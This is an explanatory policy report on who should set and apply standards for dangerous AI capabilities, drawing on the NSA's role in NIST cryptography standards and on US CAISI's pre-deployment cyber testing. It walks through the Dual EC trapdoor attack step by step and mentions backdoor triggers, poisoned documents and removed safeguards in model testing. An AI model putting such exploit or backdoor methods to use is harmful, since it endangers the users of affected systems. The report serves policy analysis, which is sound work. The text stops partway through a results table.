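# AI safety institutes and national security: who should hold the standards, and where security conflicts with international safety norms

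## AI safety institutes, safety standards and national security

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and contributes to standards. It usually has no power to regulate. Several governments have set one up since 2023. Some of the risks the institutes study, especially cyberattacks and weapons development, also concern defence ministries and intelligence agencies, which want a say in the standards and sometimes want to control them.

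Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Before release, someone must set a limit on how capable such a model can be. Someone must then test the model and decide from the results whether it exceeds that limit. Someone must also decide who learns the results: the laboratory alone, the public, allied governments, or only people with a security clearance. A civilian institute or an intelligence agency could do all of this, or a government could divide the work between them.

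### What the institutes do

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the three earliest institutes, those of the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. All three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers, responsible for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general. Their main activity was evaluation, which means testing models on tasks to find out what they can do and how they behave. The British institute's early evaluations examined whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could take sequences of actions without supervision, and how easily users could get around their safeguards. Araujo and colleagues identified research, work on standards, and cooperation with companies and other governments as the institutes' other functions.

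The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed governments into this work. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that companies at first only briefed officials about the risks of their models, and did not commit to independent testing until the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) gives two more reasons for a public tester: developers evaluated their own models with no standard approach to quality or consistency, and only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information may run certain tests, especially those that involve national security. A civilian tester checking whether a model's advice about a nerve agent is correct needs colleagues who know the right answer and are allowed to discuss it. Security agencies therefore had a part in the institutes' work from early on, regardless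 of the institutes' formal structure.

Unlike regulators, most AI safety institutes cannot demand information from companies or punish them for refusing. The European Union's AI Office is the exception. It does an institute's work but also enforces the EU's AI Act, with the power to request information and impose sanctions. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the Centre for Future Generations treats the Office as an outlier and doubts that one body can easily win AI companies' trust while policing them. Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in having no regulatory powers: the early institutes stayed small and quick, hired specialists, and avoided some of the politics of regulation.

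Most institutes depend on voluntary access, so they see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Araujo and colleagues thought that government status helped in these negotiations, because a company that refused risked stricter rules later. Access also varies in depth. Variengien and Martinet point out that a tester who can only query a finished model learns less than one who can examine its internal workings or an earlier version. Another government can also ask developers not to share their models, and an institute without legal powers can do little about such a request. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. In October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that the US administration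 had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, and had now reversed that decision.

Institutes also differ from standards bodies. The best known standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which works on AI through a joint subcommittee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a standard as a document on which subject experts reach consensus and which a recognised body approves. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes how slowly this process works for AI. ISO and the IEC are private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. They take up proposals from their members instead of setting their own agenda, typically revise a standard every five years, and sell most of what they publish. An institute,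 by contrast, has its own researchers and public money, and can in principle change a test between one model and the next.

The institutes lack breadth. Fort scored several possible groupings of countries on speed, expertise and legitimacy, meaning the trust that comes from wide participation. A group of like-minded states working through their institutes scored high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, while a group as inclusive as the ISO/IEC subcommittee scored low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. She still assigned safety thresholds for the most advanced models to the like-minded group, arguing that such thresholds reflect a country's values and appetite for risk. If she is right, the standard that matters most in the cyberattack example is also among the hardest to agree on worldwide.

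### Four things called "standards"

In these debates, "standard" can mean at least four things, and an agency may control one of them but have no say in another.

A measurement method is a procedure for finding out what a model can do. A method for measuring cyberattack ability would specify the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring. Two laboratories that follow the same method should get comparable results.

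A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra precautions begin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies' published thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. For cyber and biological misuse, it proposes deriving thresholds from expected harm, taking account of the routes by which harm could occur and the conditions under which a company releases the model. For the automation of AI research, it starts instead from the observed rate of AI progress. It follows that, for misuse, a test score that is tolerable when a company runs a model on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse, may be too high when anyone can download the model. Measurement cannot determine how much expected harm to accept, so somebody still has to make that judgment.

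A recommended practice is advice about what a careful developer does, and developers may ignore it. For example, the US institute's 2024 draft guidance on misuse, which Araujo and colleagues describe, covers how to profile likely threats, define risk thresholds and guard a model against theft.

A legal duty is a requirement that the state enforces. Under international trade rules, compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory, while compliance with a "standard" is voluntary. But a voluntary standard can become binding once policymakers refer to it in regulation, as Fort notes, so a technical committee can end up writing part of a law. The EU's AI Act relies on European standards bodies in roughly this way.

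### Setting, testing, deciding and disclosing

In ordinary trade, one body writes the standard for a toy or a kettle, a separate laboratory tests the product, and a certification body confirms that it conforms. The International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, lists testing and certification as separate parts of "conformity assessment", the procedure for determining whether a product meets an existing requirement.

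A finding that an AI model can break into power stations is itself sensitive, unlike a kettle's safety certificate, which the manufacturer wants everyone to see. Whoever controls that finding has a kind of power over everyone who wants to know it. Holding a standard for dangerous AI capabilities therefore has four parts: setting the standard, testing against it, deciding whether a model meets it, and controlling who learns the result.

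A single body can set a safety standard, test models against it, decide whether they meet it, and control who learns the result. When different bodies hold these roles, it matters how the roles are divided. US Executive Order 14409, for instance, defines the models it covers by a classified threshold of cyber capability. A tester who may not read the threshold can report a model's score but cannot say whether the model has passed. A body that decides but does not test depends on the tester's choice of tasks. A tester with no control over disclosure may find a serious danger and have no way to warn another country. The question of who holds each role arises in all eight cases that follow, one from cryptography and seven from AI governance.

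### Safety, security and the purposes of a test

Engineers separate safety from security by asking whether anyone intends the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies this distinction to AI, defining safety as protection from unintentional harm, such as accidents and design flaws, and security as protection from deliberate attack or exploitation. A chatbot that misreads a question and gives a patient the wrong dose is a safety failure, while one that an attacker tricks into writing malicious code is a security failure. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, but also describes how a safety problem can become a security problem. A model may understand requests in domains that its safety training did not effectively cover, which gives an attacker an opening.

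Governments use "safety" more broadly than engineers do. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which Araujo and colleagues quote, lists both "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" among the safety risks of advanced AI. An institute with "safety" in its name may therefore spend much of its time on what an engineer would call security, so a switch between the two words in its name is weak evidence that its tests have changed.

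Officials use "national security" to mean protecting the public from AI misuse, protecting military systems, or gaining an advantage over rivals. These purposes call for different tests.

To protect the public, a tester asks what a criminal or terrorist could do with the model. The tester usually weakens the model's refusals first, because a determined user may get round them or, with a downloadable model, remove them. The US testing centre, part of the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In the cyberattack example, the tester would have such a model try to break into practice networks and would record how far it got.

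A tester who wants to protect military systems asks what an enemy could do to a model the armed forces rely on. The enemy might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, or put false information in the documents the model reads. The tester would search for triggers and give the model doctored reports in conditions similar to those in the field. A model too weak to help any hacker could easily pass the public-protection test but fail this one.

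A government seeking advantage compares its own country's models with a rival's. A high cyberattack score is then unwelcome in a foreign model but may be welcome in a domestic one. The US centre, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Such an assessment can also be protective, because domestic firms may want to run the model. The government's purpose is therefore not always clear from the test alone.

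The aims of protecting the public and gaining an advantage over rivals conflict most over disclosure. If the test model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, an official who wants to protect the public will tell the software's maker so that everyone can install a fix. An official seeking an advantage may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against a rival, which leaves the public exposed to anyone else who finds it.

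One institution can have several of these purposes at once. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which includes unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, searches for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and assessments of international competition. The mandate also directs the centre to work with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Other governments that receive a test result from such a body have reason to ask which of these tasks produced it.

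### What other countries can inspect

International safety norms are shared expectations about what safe AI requires. States and companies express them in summit declarations, treaties, technical standards and joint testing. Most are not legally binding, and many are vague. The 2024 Seoul Statement, which announced a network of institutes, promised "complementarity and interoperability" among them, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) observes that the statement set no specific goals.

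BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that signatories of the November 2026 Paris call for AI safety and security agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of advanced models and to follow common technical standards. The companies among them also accepted some independent testing. The first signatories included Canada, France and four other countries, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. The US and Chinese governments did not sign. The French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

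No court or fine enforces a norm of this sort, so it holds only as far as the parties can see one another keeping it. If one government announces that it has tested a model and found the risk acceptable, a second government can rely on that finding only if it can read the method, see the results and, ideally, repeat the test. Otherwise it has to trust the first government's agency, including the agency's motives.

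There are good reasons for withholding some of this. Variengien and Martinet note that findings about a model's capabilities are often commercially sensitive and can affect national security. A full report of a successful cyber test could guide attackers. Governments can reduce the conflict by publishing the method and either withholding the most dangerous details or sharing them in confidence with allies. According to Libnanews, the Paris signatories chose a compromise of this type, in which non-sensitive results will go into a public directory. Much then depends on who decides which results are sensitive, because a civilian institute and an intelligence agency are unlikely to agree.

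### Three kinds of security body

"The security side" of a government consists of several organisations with different jobs. A defence ministry runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. It buys AI as well as defending against it, so it cares whether a model performs reliably in military use and can write its own requirements into a contract.

A security secretariat that answers to a prime minister coordinates the ministries, prepares decisions and settles disputes between departments. It has no troops and usually no spies. If it oversees an AI institute, testers can receive classified knowledge without the military taking over the institute, but the prime minister's office is then close to the test results.

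Some intelligence agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the defence department, both collect secret information about other countries and protect their own government's communications. Staff who collect information benefit when nobody else has noticed a weakness in a system, while staff who protect communications need people to know about it so that they can repair it. Standards writers have good reason to want the agency's advice, because few outsiders know as much about how systems fail, but they cannot easily tell which side of the agency the advice comes from.

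## An earlier case: the NSA and NIST's cryptography standards

NIST and the NSA have worked together on cryptography standards since the 1970s, and much of that history is now public. The NSA helped strengthen one civilian standard, very probably sabotaged another, and later failed to get two of its own ciphers into an international standard.

### How US law divides the work

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that gave the NSA control over a wide range of government computer systems. Congress thought it inappropriate for a military intelligence agency to control the dissemination of unclassified information, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a short history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center. In the 1987 Act, Congress made the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST a year later, responsible for computer security standards in the federal government.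 The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate".

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of 2002 kept this division. As NIST describes the law, NIST sets standards for federal systems other than national security systems, and must consult agencies such as the NSA so that its standards do not conflict with theirs. National security systems, which include those that carry classified information, follow rules issued by the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that the defence department chairs.

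The two agencies worked out the details in a 1989 memorandum, which NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), later examined during a review. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes an individual assessment by Edward Felten of Princeton University, a member of the review's expert panel, who quotes the memorandum. A working group drawn equally from both agencies reviewed new security techniques before they were made public, to ensure that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies disagreed for 60 days, either could take the matter to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until it was settled. Felten thought that a veto of this kind, if the NSA had one, would have been inappropriate and possibly contrary to the statute. The corresponding paragraph of the 2010 memorandum,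 as he quotes it, keeps the prior review but no longer requires NIST to wait until a disagreement is settled.

Formally, a civilian agency held the standard. NIST set it, outside laboratories tested products against it, and NIST's validation programme decided which products passed and published a list of them. But companies and governments around the world had also adopted NIST's standards, so the NSA was advising on the security of systems it might want to break into.

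### DES: good advice and a short key

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a block cipher, a method for scrambling fixed-size blocks of data with a secret key. An IBM team developed it around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, consulted the NSA during the process, and two features of the cipher made outsiders suspicious.

The first was the key, which was 56 bits long. IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had used 128 bits, and the initial proposal for DES had 64. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so going from 64 to 56 made an exhaustive search 256 times shorter. In the VCAT review, Felten wrote that the NSA had advocated the reduction and that he knew of no technical justification for it, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another panel member, acknowledged that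 a key much shorter than Lucifer's made DES easier to build into the hardware of the time.

The other feature was a set of unexplained changes to the cipher's S-boxes, the internal tables that replace one short string of bits with another. The changes made the cipher stronger, though critics had feared that they hid a weakness. Around 1990 the academic cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher. Coppersmith explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the designers had built in safeguards against this method from the beginning. To use it on DES, an attacker would need the encryptions of more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text they had chosen. Lipner noted that Lucifer with its original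 tables was weaker against this attack than a 56-bit key would suggest.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the better tables. Felten credits the NSA. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* Coppersmith's statement that his IBM team knew of the attack in 1974, designed the tables to defeat it, and kept quiet for 18 years on national security grounds. The two versions are compatible if IBM and the NSA worked on the tables together. Either way, the public received a helpful change and a harmful one together, without reasons for either, and for well over a decade outsiders had no good way to tell which was which.

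### Dual_EC_DRBG: how the back door works

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't guess. Computers collect a little physical randomness and expand it into a longer sequence with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret internal number, called its state, and uses it to compute both its output and its next state. Anyone who learns the state can predict all later output, including any encryption keys generated from it.

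NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a generator of this type, in June 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, the set of points that satisfy a certain equation. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number gives another point, but finding the number from the two points is infeasible when the numbers are large.

The standard specified two public points, P and Q. Write x(A) for the horizontal coordinate of a point A, and let s be the current state. The generator outputs x(sQ) with the first 16 bits removed, and its next state is x(sP). Now suppose that an attacker knows a number d such that P = dQ. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out the attack, which runs as follows:

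1. The attacker sees one output. Many protocols send some random numbers openly, so this is easy. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits.
2. For each possibility, the curve's equation gives the vertical coordinate, and so a complete point R. When the guess is right, R is sQ (or its mirror image, which makes no difference to the result).
3. The attacker multiplies R by d. Since P = dQ, the result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
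4. The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker uses it to compute the next output, checks the guess against anything else the generator has sent, and can then predict the rest.

The attacker never needs to find s. An outsider cannot feasibly calculate d from P and Q, but whoever creates the points can pick d first and derive one point from the other. The standard remedy, which NIST could easily have used, is to generate the second point by a public procedure that leaves nobody knowing d.

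### From warning to withdrawal

The NSA contributed Dual EC to a committee writing a US standard for the financial industry, and NIST later based its own text on that committee's work. In 2003, according to Bernstein and colleagues, 19 of the 24 countries voting approved an ISO draft on random-number generation that did not include Dual EC. Only the US delegation objected to the whole document, and it attached 153 pages of the American draft as a replacement. In 2005, a year before NIST, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

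People inside the process had doubts early. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on the committee where Q came from. The colleague replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key, and added that the NSA had rejected generating Q openly and had told him not to discuss it in public. By 2005 committee members knew that whoever chose the points could have a back door. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that devices already using them needed to pass NIST's validation.

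NIST compromised by adding an appendix on generating one's own points, but it advised against doing so, and its validation rules still required the original pair. In 2006, academic researchers showed that the generator's output was measurably biased. Discarding more bits would have reduced the bias and made the back door impractical, but the NSA said no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted this.

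In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, made the problem public in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They pointed out that the standard gave no derivation for Q and showed how someone with the secret number could recover the state. They did not claim that anyone had the number. In reply to a critical magazine article, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone did, and it kept the algorithm.

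New evidence emerged in September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days NIST recommended against using Dual EC. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its BSAFE software library. NIST removed the algorithm from its draft revision in April 2014.

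The case against the NSA is strong but circumstantial, because no one has published d. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which they and others replaced the points in widely used software with points for which they knew d. With a small computing cluster, they broke connections protected by one version of BSAFE in under three seconds and by another in about an hour. The back door therefore works in real products for anyone who knows d. Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose anything so slow, and was happy for others to pick their own points. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the payment to RSA or the secrecy about Q.

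### What the 2014 review found

NIST asked VCAT to find out what had gone wrong, and VCAT recruited seven outside experts. They disagreed about whether the algorithm had been weakened deliberately. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Lipner saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent but did not have enough information to say whether it had been complicit. The panel had limited access to original documents, and the NSA itself was reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release.

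They agreed much more about the failure at NIST. NIST had no elliptic curve experts on staff at the time, so it deferred to the NSA on the part of the standard where independent judgment mattered most. It also kept poor records of objections and how it handled them. NIST staff told the panel that they had asked themselves whether the algorithm had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. The second question is better because NIST could answer it without knowing the NSA's motives.

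VCAT recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly and use competitions where appropriate. It said NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". VCAT also asked NIST's leadership to seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever it hindered independent work. NIST told the panel that it would now acknowledge all NSA contributions in the relevant standards.

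Ron Rivest, another panel member and a co-inventor of the RSA algorithm, wrote in an assessment quoted by Threatpost that few people may have been harmed directly, but that the damage to NIST's credibility was "considerable". He wrote that every other standard NIST had developed with the NSA now needed a critical review.

### AES, and the refusal of Simon and Speck

The panel already had a better model in the open international competition that NIST had run to replace DES, which produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Cryptographers from many countries took part and tried to break the candidates in public, and two Belgians designed the winner. Lipner described the contest in the VCAT review as fair and well executed. The NSA later approved this civilian standard for protecting classified US information, and AES became the usual choice worldwide.

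In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two block ciphers it had designed for small devices with little computing power. Proposals to add them to an ISO standard followed, and two of the NSA's designers edited the project. In the first round of comments, the United States and Russia were in favour, while Germany and Norway objected.

Unlike Dual EC, the ciphers were fully public, and no one had found a practical attack on the full versions. Delegates wanted the reasoning behind the designs. Designers normally explain which attacks they tried and how they chose the number of rounds, the repeated scrambling steps that give a cipher its safety margin. The NSA supplied such a document only in 2017, and critics complained that its security analysis mostly cited other people's published work. The designers claimed that at least 25 per cent of the rounds remained beyond any known attack. Sceptical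 delegates calculated lower figures from the same document for many versions, including every version of Speck. The NSA's editors said that the critics had misread the text, but declined to say whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not yet found.

Dual EC also came up in the discussions. An article on an East Carolina University website quotes Tomer Ashur, a Belgian delegate, as saying that "spying agencies have no place in civilian standardization" and that people who cannot justify their decisions cannot expect trust. It also quotes Neal Ziring of the NSA, who defended both designs as good ciphers that had undergone years of analysis inside and outside the agency.

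In April 2018, after three ballots without a consensus, eight of the 16 countries at the meeting voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group said that the ciphers lacked the confidence a standard requires, but that it was not judging their security. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO still published standards for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags in November 2018. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in 2024.

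Delegates might have asked the same questions of any designer, but they would probably have accepted less detailed answers from an agency without the NSA's record. If so, Dual EC was still hurting the United States' credibility more than a decade after ISO adopted it.

### What carries over to AI

The first lesson is that formal control of a standard means little without the expertise to use it. NIST had full legal authority over Dual EC but still let the NSA choose the part that made the back door possible. Testing did not catch the back door because laboratories checked whether products followed the standard, and the back door was part of the standard. A civilian AI institute that relies on an intelligence agency to say which cyber capabilities are dangerous could end up in the same position, even if its own staff run every test.

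The remedy applies less well to AI safety institutes. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. NIST could therefore publish AES in full and invite anyone to attack it. An institute cannot do the same with a cyberattack test whose tasks or results could guide attackers. Publishing the tasks can also spoil the test, since developers may train later models on them.

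DES is closer to the AI case because the cipher was public while the best method of attacking it was secret. Outsiders took some 15 years to rediscover the method and confirm that the tables were sound. Companies now replace their leading AI models within months, so similar confirmation would come far too late to help anyone decide whether to trust a test result.

NIST has issued a standard with secret contents before. In the early 1990s the NSA and the FBI promoted telephone encryption that used a classified algorithm, with two government agencies each holding part of a master key. NIST's standard for the system left out the technical details. As Lipner recounts in the VCAT review, industry and some members of Congress strongly opposed the scheme, and it had ended by the early 2000s. Customers could refuse it because they had other ciphers to choose from. The United States has now classified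 its threshold for cyber capability and given the NSA a part in applying it, and an AI developer cannot so easily choose another government's threshold.

The feared abuse differs too. With Dual EC, people worried that the NSA had put a hidden weakness into everyone's products. An agency that tests AI models could gain an advantage without altering anything, by keeping quiet about the flaws a model finds. Preventing that would take a rule about who receives the findings and how soon, because openness about how the agency wrote the test would not prevent it.

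## The United States, 2023 to May 2026: a civilian centre with defence testers

NIST, which had let the NSA choose the critical part of Dual EC, also runs the US government's tests of advanced AI models, and the NSA and other defence bodies take part. This time the government has published much of how the work is divided, so outsiders can see roughly where civilian control begins and ends.

### A safety institute inside NIST

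In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that assigned the Commerce Department a range of AI work. A month later the department created the US AI Safety Institute at NIST to carry out that work, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute also formed a consortium of academic, industry and civic partners, as Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reports.

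National security was only part of the institute's brief. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) lists risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. When NIST presented the institute's strategy in May 2024, it started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Those principles made NIST, a measurement agency, a natural choice for the work, but they didn't settle what would happen when the science involved secret information.

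### The memorandum of October 2024

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing among agencies. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of the most advanced models before release, covering cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. Where appropriate, the tests would also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. The Department of Energy would lead all assessment of nuclear risk.

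Classified testing went to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. It was to work through its AI Security Center and coordinate with the institute. The Department of Energy was to build facilities for testing nuclear and radiological risks and complete initial evaluations of a model within 30 days of receiving it. It would test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out hidden abilities.

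For chemical and biological weapons, the institute and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security first had to draw up a testing plan within 210 days, in consultation with the defence department. Biden asked them to include safeguards against anyone misconstruing the tests as work on offensive weapons. The worry is reasonable, because a foreign government that learns of a secret American programme testing whether AI can help design a pathogen has only Washington's word that the purpose is defensive.

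The defence department kept control over what it bought. Any agency could test a model it was considering acquiring, and the institute was not responsible for judging whether a model suited national security use.

Biden also required agencies that tested AI systems for safety to send their results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the protections for classified information. The institute would share its own results with the President's national security adviser, other agencies and the developer, and would report to the President at least once a year. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally be the one to tell the developer.

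These rules would have helped with one problem that Dual EC exposed, because the NSA could not keep its evaluation results to itself. But its tests were classified by design, so the civilian institute would benefit only if it had staff with the right clearances. The 30-day rule applied to evaluations of models and did not clearly cover a software flaw that a model discovered during a test, which might be more valuable than the evaluation results. The testing provisions also did not require anyone to publish results or share them with allies.

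### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired, to put the memorandum's approach into practice. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members. The defence department took part through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, and through the NSA. The other members were the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health.

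The taskforce's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The last was not among the risks the memorandum had listed for the institute's own tests. Members contribute expertise and facilities, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which experts act as attackers. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

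Chairing such a group gives the civilian side influence over the agenda, but not the knowledge NIST lacked when it accepted Dual EC. The centre has since acquired some knowledge of its own about cyber risks. One of its main hacking tests draws on a training platform at Arizona State University, and another comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, so its staff can check an NSA opinion against evidence that did not come from the NSA. They have no comparable independence on nuclear weapons, where the Department of Energy holds the secret information and leads the work.

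When the taskforce began work, Donald Trump had just won the presidential election and planned to repeal the executive order behind the institute. Defense One reported doubts about whether the institute would survive.

### A new name and a new mission

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". He evidently objected to the previous administration's idea of what security required.

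Much of the old work continued. CAISI remained at NIST, acted as the industry's main contact in government, made voluntary agreements with developers and led unclassified tests. It also continued to develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. Lutnick added the intelligence community by name, but the White House had already promised the institute closer links with intelligence agencies in a 2024 fact sheet, reproduced by The American Presidency Project.

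Lutnick named a narrower range of risks than Biden had. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not mention privacy, discrimination or freedom of expression, for which Biden had requested tests, or the risk of models acting on their own, which Biden had also named. "Such as" leaves room for that last risk, but a strict reading of "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that no one has yet observed.

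Lutnick also added tasks that concerned other countries. CAISI was to compare American and "adversary" AI systems, track the adoption of foreign models and international competition, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It was to represent US interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The Biden administration had also wanted American leadership, but its memorandum measured success partly by US leadership in developing effective global norms. Under Lutnick, the centre was to resist some of the rules that other governments might write, as well as secure the American dominance of international standards described earlier. All six of his tasks remain in the centre's current mandate, where NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

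Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. MacKenzie is largely right about the testing and Carvao about the purpose, which matters more to a foreign regulator. CAISI's instructions include opposing European rules that it considers burdensome. If it tells a European official that an American model is safe enough, the finding may still be correct, but the official has more reason to ask for the evidence.

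### Inside a pre-deployment test

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements covering joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, which brought the total to five major laboratories, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. According to NIST, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

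If one of these companies has nearly finished a model with strong hacking skills, it can choose to give CAISI access before release, often to a version with weaker safeguards. System-level safeguards are filters around the model that block certain requests or answers, and a company can switch them off for the testers. Model-level safeguards are refusals the model learned in training. In its published comparisons, CAISI turned off the filters of American models to measure their full capabilities but left the trained refusals in place, so the scores may understate what a version without refusals could do.

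One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model earns up to 16 flags for results that range from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57 per cent of the available flags, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 41 per cent.

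Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support work in classified environments. Testers can therefore use secret knowledge, such as how a hostile state's hackers operate, without revealing it to the company. The participating agencies also give CAISI regular feedback through TRAINS.

Afterwards the government learns what the model can do, and the company can choose whether to use the findings to improve its product. CAISI may also test the model again after its public release. Some of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by that May covered models that were still unreleased, but NIST did not list the models or their results in its announcement.

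### What CAISI published about Chinese models

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directed it to study the most advanced ones and publish its findings. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI did not need the developers' cooperation.

The first report appeared on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Reports followed on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's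 Kimi K3.

All of these models trailed the best American models at hacking. The table gives one cyber result for each. Cybench and CTF-Archive-Diamond consist of "capture the flag" problems, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Chinese model | Report | Cyber test | Score | Best US result in the comparison |
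|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
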